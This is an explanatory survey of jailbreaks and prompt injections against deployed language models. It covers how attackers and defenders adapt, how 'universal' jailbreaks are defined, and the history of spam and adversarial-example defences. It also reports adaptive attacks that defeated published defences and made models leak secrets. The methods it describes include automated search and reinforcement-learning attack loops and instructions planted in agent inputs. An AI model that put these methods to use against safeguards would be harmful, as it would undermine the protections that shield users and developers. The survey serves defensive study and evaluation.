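# How attackers and defenders of deployed language models adapt to each other

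## Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the systems they target

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that answers written requests. Companies that offer these models to the public set rules on what the models may help with and train them to refuse, for instance, requests for help making weapons or breaking into computers. Some users try to get around the rules by rewording refused requests, testing them again, trying them on other companies' models and sharing what works. The companies respond with filters, retraining, account bans and rewards for people who report weaknesses. This contest has run in public since at least early 2023, when a website for sharing these reworded requests opened, and researchers have since tried to measure how fast each side moves and what each move requires.

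### Terms

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its developer meant it to refuse. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines this formally. An attacker starts with a harmful prompt P that the model M would refuse, applies a transformation T to it, and receives the response R = M(T(P)). The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, human or automated, finds that R fulfils P. The judge compares the response with the original request because the transformed prompt may look nothing like it.

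Most jailbreaks that people share have two parts, which *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) calls the *exploit* and the *payload*. Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot that must never give away the ending of a crime novel. The payload is the question "who is the murderer in this book?", and the exploit is whatever story or disguise a customer adds to get an answer. If the same exploit works for almost any title in the shop, it is a *universal jailbreak*. The paper's example of a shared prompt ends in a blank where the user puts the payload.

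In a *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and these turn the model against its user's intent. For example, the bookshop's chatbot might read online reviews before recommending a novel, and an author might hide an instruction in a review to recommend his own. The customer then gets bad advice despite having done nothing improper. The taxonomy from the US standards body, NIST (2025), lists jailbreaks as one kind of direct prompting attack and indirect prompt injection as a separate class. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead separate the route by which an attack enters from what the attacker wants, and they count an injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy. By their test, the author's hidden instruction is only an injection, but one that made the chatbot print the endings of novels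 would also be a jailbreak.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of requests, on which an attack works, and the two shares can be very different.

### How universal is "universal"?

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), contrasts a one-off toxic answer with a recipe that someone can reuse to get accurate, harmful information. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains more fully why universal jailbreaks matter. The answers have to be reliable because a person without expertise cannot check them. The jailbreak has to work on nearly every step of a dangerous project, and such projects have many steps. The answers also have to be detailed because general knowledge is not enough. A jailbreak that lacks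 any of these properties helps a novice much less.

Testing for that means choosing thresholds, and hardly any two groups have chosen the same ones. Sharma and colleagues, at Anthropic, set the threshold at ten queries. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, set it at eight. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for ten answers from one prompt, and its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for five. The research organisation FAR.AI uses a percentage, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the standard in words.

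| Source | What an attack must do to count as universal |
|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Work on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain; in the test, answer all ten, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Work on "a majority" of queries; in the test, answer all eight at half the detail. More than five counts as "high-risk" |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | Answer all ten questions with one prompt, from a clean chat |
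| OpenAI, April 2026 | Answer all five questions with one prompt, from a clean chat, without setting off moderation |
| Timm and colleagues | Succeed on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains |
| UK AI Security Institute | Work across a range of malicious requests on a given model, with accuracy close to that of an unguarded one |

A claim that a model has or lacks a universal jailbreak means little without knowing which definition it uses. An attack that gets answers to six queries out of eight works on a majority of them and counts as high-risk under Cunningham and colleagues' criteria, but it fails their test for a universal jailbreak. It also just misses FAR.AI's threshold, which requires more than 75%. The definition matters for headline results too. Sharma and colleagues report that no tester found a universal jailbreak, and that nobody got more than six answers out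 of ten, which is still a majority, when the answers had to be about as detailed as an unguarded model's.

### The layers of a deployed system

A commercial chatbot applies several defences to each request, and the company that runs it can change some of them far faster than others.

The model's own training is the slowest defense to change. Developers fine-tune a model on selected examples until it refuses harmful requests by itself. Refusals then add almost no overhead, but as Xu and colleagues point out, each model must be trained separately, which takes computing, expertise and data. Piet and colleagues judge that the safety training in deployed models often runs months or more behind the latest jailbreaks because retraining a large model is expensive.

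The system prompt, at the other extreme, is a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation and that the model gives priority over the user's messages. The operator can rewrite it in seconds, and sometimes an attacker can too. Mia and colleagues assume an outside attacker who controls the user's messages and outside content but cannot change the system prompt. This assumption fits a chat window, but a customer who connects through an API usually writes the system prompt, so Timm and colleagues list it among the parts of the input that an attack can manipulate.

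*Safeguard classifiers* are separate models that screen prompts or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Sharma and colleagues describe Anthropic's first version, which starts from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates example conversations from the list, and the developers train two classifiers on them. One screens the incoming prompt, and the other checks the answer as the main model produces it and can cut it off partway. To cover a new danger, the developers edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

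A fair estimate for such an update is days or weeks, though dated examples are scarce. Piet and colleagues retrained an experimental detector every week. Anthropic restored access to its model Claude Fable 5 on July 1, 2026, after 18 days of US government controls. According to the security vendor F5, the model returned with a new classifier. If work on the classifier began when the controls did, it took under three weeks.

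Every classifier blocks some harmless requests (false positives) and misses some attacks (false negatives). A stricter setting misses fewer attacks but blocks more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers increased the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 additional refusals per million requests, and raised computing costs by 23.7%. The 2026 version flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or 500 requests per million.

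Account monitoring targets users rather than single messages. The developer looks for accounts that keep probing the system and bans them. A ban takes effect immediately, but the developer has to notice the account first, and the user can open another or switch to a competitor.

Access rules decide who may use a model and in what form. The developer normally sets them, although a government can step in, as it did in the Fable 5 episode. The most consequential choice is whether to let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The UK AI Security Institute notes that people who hold the weights can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any classifier, and that the developer cannot patch a copy it does not host.

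### Who takes part

Casual users mostly want a single answer or some fun, and they try a prompt they found online. They risk a suspended account, but more often the prompt doesn't work. Timm and colleagues expect public prompts copied word for word to work less well because companies patch the ones that circulate widely.

Hobbyists write and publish those prompts. On JailbreakChat, a website that operated from early 2023 to 2024, people uploaded universal jailbreaks and logged-in users voted them up or down according to whether they worked. Contributors gain reputation, but developers can read the site too, so publishing an exploit helps to get it blocked. The platform that hosts the prompts gains visitors and has to decide what to take down.

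Criminals have reason to keep an exploit secret, since it then lasts longer. Timm and colleagues cite lone attackers who used models in planning shootings and bombings, and states that used them for cyberattacks. The company hosting a model has a record of each attempt and may act on it. But an attacker refused by one model can look for another with weaker safeguards.

Paid testers attack with permission, a practice called *red-teaming*. Anthropic invited 405 people to try Sharma and colleagues' system and offered up to $15,000; testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026 and requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which limits what they can say about their results. Testers in such programmes get legal cover but may well work many hours without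 earning a reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers outside these programmes have no safe and reliable way to tell a company what they have found, even though companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it.

Developers risk harm and scandal if their defences are too weak, but they can also lose paying customers if those defences block harmless requests.

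### The cycle of adaptation

Attackers and defenders adapt to each other in a cycle. Someone finds an exploit, and that person or others alter the prompt to make variants and re-test them, often on several models. Some share what works, and it spreads. Developers detect the exploit in their own traffic, on public sites or through a tester's report, and update one or more layers. The update blocks some variants and misses others, and attackers start again from those that still work. Over time, the attacks a classifier receives come to differ from those it was trained on, which researchers call drift.

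Anthropic has published an example of this cycle from work on its own classifiers. The 2025 version judged prompts and answers separately, and further testing found attacks whose harmful content was apparent only when the question and answer were read together. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a classifier that reads the answer alongside the question. Testers had found 13 high-risk attacks on the older design in 695,000 queries, and they found 2 on the new one in 226,000. That is about half the rate, but the counts are small, and two more finds against the new design would have made the rates roughly equal. The new classifier also used about 50% more compute, so the team put a lighter one in front of it that passes on only the suspicious tenth of traffic. No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for this two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did,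 with substantial effort and automated tools.

Attackers can adapt faster than defenders. An attacker can vary and re-test a prompt within a minute, whereas updating a classifier takes days or weeks and training a model takes months. But the developer of a hosted model has one large advantage, because a single update reaches every user at once.

Much research leaves this loop out. A *static attack* is fixed before the defence exists or without regard to it, while an *adaptive attack* changes in response to the defence. Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks, because a repeated search against a live model costs too much to run across hundreds of requests. They accept that static attacks tend to plateau against the best-defended models, where adaptive attacks can do better. They insist that a model that passes their test has met only a minimum standard.

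### Why one success rate will not do

If someone tries an exploit 100 times on each of ten requests and it works once on each, its success rate is 1% per attempt and 100% per request. The per-attempt rate is useful to a developer who wants to know how much bad traffic gets through, while the per-request rate is useful to an attacker willing to keep trying.

Other choices affect the measured success rate as much. In an automated test by Sharma and colleagues, a model guarded by classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts. The same model without classifiers refused 14%, so nearly all of the protection came from the classifiers. If the unguarded model had refused 90%, the same 95% would have shown that the classifiers added little. Mia and colleagues argue that a success rate against a defended model is misleading unless readers also know the rate for the undefended model. The success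 rate also depends on the judge. FAR.AI's automated judge missed 23.6% of the responses that human reviewers counted as jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the rest, so FAR.AI's reported success rates are probably too low.

Results also depend on which model is tested and when it was released. The UK AI Security Institute needed ten minutes to break one leading system and over seven hours to break another released six months later. Even successive versions from one company are hard to rank. In tests by Timm and colleagues, their expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the counts in the other four domains stayed comparable or rose.

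Which of two defenses looks stronger can depend on whether attackers' effort is measured in queries or hours. Testers found high-risk attacks at almost the same rate per thousand queries against Anthropic's lower-compute two-stage system (0.00878) as against the single classifier it replaced (0.00885). But they needed fewer hours to find them in the two-stage system, 33 on average, so it was weaker by that measure.

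### Where the evidence comes from

No single method covers the whole cycle of attack and defense. The history of spam filtering and malware detection shows how similar contests went over decades, though with different technology. Controlled experiments can isolate one step, such as varying a prompt or retraining a classifier, but provide little evidence of whether real attackers behave that way. Public competitions attract many motivated people, who work under rules and for prizes. Studies of online communities cover only what people share. Independent testers compare companies on equal terms, but only at one moment.

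All of these lack the developers' own traffic. Piet and colleagues write that testing a detector on that traffic would be the most accurate method, but that privacy restrictions rule it out. As a substitute, they collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from public sources, covering February to December 2023, and used votes on JailbreakChat to estimate how often people used each exploit. This estimate is rough, and it leaves out people who keep their exploits private.

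Developers see real attacks on their systems but publish little data on them. One of the few published figures comes from a live trial in which Anthropic's classifiers flagged 0.05% of traffic. That rate doesn't show how much of the flagged traffic was hostile or how many attacks went unflagged.

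## What spam filtering, malware detection and adversarial examples showed earlier

Spammers, malware authors and academic researchers evaded machine-learning systems long before anyone jailbroke a chatbot. In all three fields, defences did well against attacks that people had already collected and much worse against later ones. The reasons differed by field, and only some apply to language models.

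### Spam filtering as a game

Many early spam filters used naive Bayes, which gives each word a score for how much more often it appears in spam than in ordinary mail. The filter adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. This worked well until spammers began adding words common in ordinary mail and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Developers adjusted the filters, and spammers then found new ways around them.

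Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled this as a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer pays for every change to a message and gains something if the message gets through. He turns a message x into a disguised version x′ only if

W(x, x′) < ΔU

where W is the total cost of the changes and ΔU is what he gains by getting past the filter. In the main experiment a delivered message was worth 20 and each added word cost 1, so he could afford about 20 extra words.

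The spammer's best plan is to find the cheapest set of changes that brings the score below the threshold. The developer's best reply is a filter that works backwards from that plan. For each incoming message x′, the new filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have disguised as x′:

P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x for which A(x) = x′

Here A is the spammer's plan for disguising messages, and a message he leaves unchanged counts as its own disguised version. A message padded with innocent words then looks suspicious if it is exactly what A would produce from an advertisement.

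Dalvi and colleagues tested a filter designed to anticipate a spammer's changes, using 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages, and it missed all 481 after a simulated spammer added words to them. The new filter missed 93 under the same attack and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

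The recovery depends on generous assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs, the spammer knows exactly how the original filter works, and he doesn't expect the developer to anticipate him. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to evade it. They found efficient methods for filters that just add up scores, and tested them on real spam data. Their attacker is closer to someone probing a chatbot today, who can see the replies but not the model.

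Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds, and it never reached a stable outcome. The spammer added innocent words to his messages, so the retrained filter stopped treating those words as innocent. He then dropped them, and a round later the filter treated them as innocent again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels. Dalvi and colleagues argue that methods for tracking changing data don't solve this, because they allow for data that changes over time but not in response to the filter.

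### Malware detectors that age

Malware changes too, so a detector trained on last year's samples has to detect families that appeared later. By 2018, some published detectors for Android phones had near-perfect scores. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) suspected in *TESSERACT* that these scores were too high. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and re-tested two well-known detectors. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most of the malware and most of its alarms are correct.

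The usual test shuffles all the apps and trains the detectors on a random part of them, so the training data includes close relatives of malware that nobody would have seen yet in real use. The detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83 on this test. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained them only on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

The mix of apps mattered as much as the dates. With training and test sets that were both 90% malware, the second detector scored 0.96 instead of 0.32, even with the dates in the right order. Real app stores contain far more harmless apps than malicious ones, so 0.32 is the realistic score.

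The experiment does not show how much of the decline came from deliberate evasion. Harmless apps also change, and malware authors write new programs for reasons unrelated to a particular detector. Whatever the cause, a detector needs new training data to stay useful. Retraining may not be enough, since an extended version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that retrained detectors may still perform unevenly over time.

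### Image defences that failed once attackers adapted

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Image researchers usually agree on a limit for the alteration. A common limit lets each pixel value change by at most 8 steps out of 256, which leaves the picture looking the same to a person.

An attacker with full access to an image classifier can search automatically for changes to an image that make the model misclassify it. The attacker computes the gradient, which shows how to adjust each pixel to increase the model's error, then makes a small adjustment and repeats both steps hundreds or thousands of times. This works so well that many defence papers used it as their standard test.

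Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. All nine were presented as resistant to an attacker who knew everything about the model. Seven depended on making the gradient missing, random or numerically useless, which stopped the standard attack but did not eliminate the altered images that would fool the model. The three researchers replaced the broken gradients with approximations and attacked again, within the limits each defence's paper had set. Four of the seven defences fell to 0% accuracy, two to 5% and 9%, and the last to 55%.

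The other two defences did not depend on broken gradients. The stronger one, adversarial training, trains the model on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. It had the best result against a full-sized pixel change on a standard set of small colour photographs, but its accuracy under attack was still only 47%.

Athalye and colleagues pointed out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that none does. To help expose weak tests, they also listed five warning signs of a broken gradient, but cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Other researchers nevertheless began to use the list as a fixed test, accepting defences that showed none of the signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warned that a defence can rely on broken gradients without showing the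 signs.

Testing habits improved. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, almost no new defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. The group then attacked thirteen recent defences and reduced the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of an ordinary model. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. The designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own, so the attack they called adaptive was in effect static.

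Language-model agents now appear able to automate some adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could, because each defence needs its own attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of real image defences and 24 simplified ones written as exercises. The best agent on the real implementations broke 21% of them, and another broke 13% of those but 75% of the exercises. The models behind these agents are now well over a year old, so the share is probably higher today.

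### Why a fixed test can favour the weaker filter

The same mistake runs through much of this history, and a little notation makes it plain. Let L(d, a) be the share of attempts with attack a that get past defence d. A static test reports L(d, a) for attacks that the tester picked in advance. Attackers, however, respond to the defence they meet, and they will choose whichever attack gets past it most often. The developer therefore wants the defence with the smallest worst case:

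min over d of [ max over a of L(d, a) ]

Adversarial training follows this pattern directly. It looks for the worst small change to each image and then trains the model to withstand it.

Suppose a developer must choose between two filters, and there are two known ways of attacking them.

| | Attack 1 gets through | Attack 2 gets through | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 5% | 80% | 80% |
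| Filter B | 60% | 10% | 60% |

If the benchmark contains only attack 1, filter A scores much better. The developer installs it and expects 50 of every 1,000 attempts to succeed, but attackers use attack 2, and 800 succeed. With filter B, they would have chosen attack 1, and 600 would have succeeded. Filter B performs poorly, but it still stops more attempts than filter A when attackers can choose between the two attacks.

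Switching filters after each wave of attacks doesn't help for long. If the developer replaces A with B, attackers return to attack 1, and if A comes back they return to attack 2, much as the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game kept dropping and reusing the same words. Blocking everything that either filter flags works better, because attack 1 then succeeds at most 5% of the time and attack 2 at most 10%. But this also blocks every harmless message that either filter wrongly flags, and attackers can still look for a third method that passes both.

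So far the example assumes that both attacks take the same resources per try. Suppose a success is worth 10 to the attacker, attack 1 takes no resources, and each try at attack 2 takes resources worth c to him. Against filter A, attack 1 gains him 0.5 per try on average and attack 2 gains him 8 − c. He switches to attack 2 only if c is below 7.5. If c is higher, he stays with attack 1, and filter A is the better choice. Much of the argument about how to test defences is about how large c is.

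### Do real attackers go to this much trouble?

Some security researchers think gradient-based attacks rarely happen in practice. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that came from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which looks for websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that phishers had used for decades, but no sign that the attackers had computed gradients.

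In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on algorithms. Counting queries would therefore miss most of what the winning attack required, which was people's time. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from leading security conferences, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

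Attackers can also learn little from real systems. As Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, Facebook's spam detector has four layers, the first of which block attackers who send large numbers of queries. Its final answer is delayed, so a spammer may not learn which message led to his detection, or even that a machine-learning system was involved. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for network intrusion detectors, since outsiders cannot query them and the easiest attacks require no knowledge of the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world cases of adversarial attacks and discounts, among others, those in which academics attacked a system without malice or the attack would not have achieved a criminal's aims.

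This is good evidence that simple tricks were enough, but weaker evidence that nobody used anything more sophisticated. The phishing sample was made up of pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed a computed attack that made the detector confident a page was harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee et al., 2025) tested detectors that compare a page's appearance with known brands on up to 451,514 real phishing pages. Many of the pages that escaped detection used simple methods, such as removing the logo or writing "facebook" in capitals. Small changes to logos that the researchers computed also evaded detection, and changes that fooled one detector carried over to others. Phishers apparently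 hadn't used this harder method because the easy ones still worked, so better detectors could lead them to adopt it.

The opposing view is that a defence should withstand the strongest possible attacker, not just current ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) takes this position from cryptography, where designers assume an opponent who knows the system and has ample computing power. It argues that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a scientific reason to study worst cases. A model that beats people on ordinary inputs can do no better than guessing under attack, and ordinary accuracy scores don't reveal this.

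The two groups mostly measure different things. Apruzzese and colleagues study what attackers will do at present prices, while Nasr and colleagues study what a determined attacker could do. In the example above, a developer needs both the 80% and the value of c. He may spend money defending against an attack that nobody can afford if he relies only on a worst-case test, but with only an incident record, he won't have any warning when that attack becomes cheap.

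Attackers can also adapt to their target without gradients. The contest winners did so by hand over hundreds of queries, and people who write jailbreaks do so all the time. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search with random choices.

### How language models change the contest

Image researchers could agree on a limit on how much an attacker may change a picture, because an attack counts only if the picture still looks the same to a person. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack on a classifier. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that jailbreaks have no such limit, since a model should never give a dangerous answer, whatever the prompt. The attacker may write a story, hold a long conversation or send pages of nonsense. With images,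 the limit let researchers prove that some defences would withstand every allowed change. Rando and colleagues see little hope of comparable proofs for language models.

Chatbots resemble spam filters more than image classifiers in how freely attackers can change the input. Spammers could rewrite a message however they liked as long as it still sold the product, and people writing jailbreaks have similar freedom as long as the chatbot's answer is still useful to them.

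Text is also harder to search automatically than images. Words, unlike pixel brightness, can't be changed by small amounts, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement might help. By Nasr and colleagues' count, one well-known method takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find an ending of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Both they and Rando and colleagues report that skilled people still find jailbreaks that automated methods miss. With images, attack programs usually did far better than any human could by hand.

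A good test result is harder to interpret for a chatbot than for an image classifier. Testers learn something about the worst case when a well-adapted gradient attack fails on a classifier, but a patient person might still succeed against a chatbot where an automated attack failed. A serious test of a chatbot therefore has to include people, which is expensive. Nasr and colleagues used both programs and people when they tested twelve defences for language models. The gap between automated and human attackers may be narrowing as developers build automated attackers on stronger models.

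Sharing further reduces the effort an attack takes. Many jailbreaks are ordinary prose that anyone can copy, understand and rewrite, unlike altered pixels, which software usually generates and which mean nothing to a reader. In the earlier example, the first person to find attack 2 may put a lot of effort into it, but once he posts it online, c is close to zero for everyone else. The argument that attackers will avoid methods that take a lot of effort therefore holds for a chatbot only until someone publishes such a method, and perhaps again after the developer has blocked it.

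Anyone with an account can also send a chatbot an attack prompt and see within seconds whether it worked. By contrast, outsiders cannot query a network intrusion detector, and they have to wait for results from Facebook's spam detector. Attackers still cannot compute gradients without the model's weights, and the developer may ban them for repeated attempts.

A spam filter does one task, while people use the same language model to write code, translate letters and study chemistry. Testers can count a spam filter's mistakes against known labels, but with a chatbot they must decide whether an answer is harmful and whether the defence has made the model less useful elsewhere. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence can score almost perfectly just because its filter resembles the automated judge in the test, and it can also look safe by refusing everything. Companies also change their models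 without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats a test may be testing a different system.

### Lessons that still hold

The oldest lesson is to test a finished defence with attacks chosen for it, and this applies at least as strongly to language models as to image models. Researchers have not always followed it. Nasr and colleagues complain that many papers test new defences on fixed lists of published jailbreaks, or run a standard attack program without adapting it, and they consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier. A list of old jailbreaks is still useful for checking that a known vulnerability stays fixed.

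Pendlebury and colleagues' rule about dates applies directly to jailbreak detectors. If developers train a detector on a random half of a collection and test it on the other half, the training half will probably contain variants of the test prompts, so the detector's score will be too high. They should instead train it on earlier prompts and test it on later ones, which they can do with Piet and colleagues' dated collection.

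The warning about testing on unrealistic mixtures of attacks and harmless messages also applies to language models. If a safeguard classifier catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, about 99% of its alarms are correct on a test set that is half attacks. But if only one message in 1,000 is an attack, a million messages contain 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless messages. The classifier catches 900 of the attacks and flags 9,990 of the harmless messages, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. A developer who banned every flagged account would mostly ban ordinary customers.

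## Experiments on changing and re-testing prompts

Researchers have automatically varied and re-tested prompts to measure how well defences hold against someone who keeps trying. Far more requests succeed after repeated attempts than on the first. The size of the increase depends on how many attempts the developer allows and on whether the model is slightly weak on every request or very weak on a few.

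### How the loop works

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes prompts, scores how close each came to working, selects the best and updates how he produces new ones. A customer of the bookshop chatbot might ask about the murderer in several ways and get a vague hint from one version and flat refusals to the rest. He would then keep the version that got the hint and rewrite it.

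Scoring attempts automatically is difficult. If the score records only whether an attempt worked, the program can't distinguish near misses from hopeless tries, and the search becomes random guessing. A more detailed score helps, but the program may raise it without producing a better attack. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacking model got high scores by repeating a phrase many times, although this showed nothing about the defence. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

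The loop takes four main forms:

- Gradient methods use the model's weights to choose replacement words. Nasr and colleagues used them against only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks. The attacking model read how the defence worked, made five attempts in a row at each task and saw the reply and score each time. After 32 such sessions per task, training adjusted its weights towards whatever had scored well.
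- Search leaves the attacking model's weights alone and keeps a pool of past attempts instead. A language model reads some of them with their results and writes eight new ones, and another model rates each from 1 to 10.
- Human attackers do all four steps themselves, usually a few prompts at a time.

The other three can work without the weights. Some attacks need only the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and others need only the text of its replies, which is all a customer in a chat window gets. The reinforcement-learning attacks used next-word probabilities for scoring, so an outsider could not repeat them exactly on most commercial chatbots.

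### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported attacks on twelve defences of four types. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences had originally been near zero.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, and RPO adds text automatically tuned to make the model refuse. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign instead train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are safeguard classifiers.

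The remaining two defenses rely on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a hidden key and ignore the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model doesn't repeat the key. MELON runs an agent (a model that can act through tools such as email) a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions again, they probably came from planted instructions.

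Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers, and in every case tested against StruQ. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites an earlier attack that had also reached 100% on Circuit Breakers after three changes to the designers' own test. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker could make the model do a task other than the one assigned with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Search raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign from a reported 2% to 96%.

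The team tested the other seven on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated email, travel and workplace messages while an attacker plants instructions in what it reads. The table gives the share of 80 scenarios in which the attack succeeded and the median number of queries before the first success.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini, search | Median queries |
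|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search attack succeeded against the undefended model in three quarters of scenarios. Anyone who ran only the static test would have concluded that the model needed no protection.

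Nasr and colleagues warn that the figures for the twelve defences may not be comparable. They generally tested each defence on its designers' own benchmark, with the attack they thought most likely to work. Even within the table, small differences mean little, because the search ran once per scenario and its results varied a lot between runs. GPT-5 Mini did worse with Protect AI's filter than without it, which may be due to chance or to the tasks the team had to exclude for that filter.

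Knowing how the defence worked helped the attacker but was often unnecessary. On the open model Llama 3.3, search defeated the MELON defence in 76% of scenarios when the attacking model wasn't told how MELON worked, and in 95% when it was. A defence that depends on secrecy therefore loses some of its value when its design becomes public, although MELON gave little protection even against an attacker who didn't know its design.

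In choosing the twelve defences, Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside material, because planted text could not have changed the plan in most of their scenarios. They add that such systems suit only some tasks. Their results are strong evidence against defences that rely on a model to recognise an attack, but much weaker evidence about systems that limit what a deceived model can do.

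Later tests had similar results. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran an adaptive attacker for hundreds of rounds against nine set-ups meant to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with its default safety settings, leaked all three of their secrets, the first two within ten rounds. Ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Code can easily search for a known secret, but no check that simple exists for dangerous chemistry advice.

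*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a defence that restricts an agent's actions. Attack success stayed low under adaptive attack, falling from 4.2% to 2.6%, but this result is preliminary and comes from a sample of three.

### The contest with human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges covered ten models and five defences. Participants wrote text that the agent would encounter while working, watched its reasoning and actions live, and learned immediately whether the attack had worked. A real attacker would see far less of a victim's agent, but could practise using their own account.

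People and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries. But this compares one run of the program with the best result from a large crowd. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Skilled people were still ahead in late 2025, but the comparison with individuals is based on only these three.

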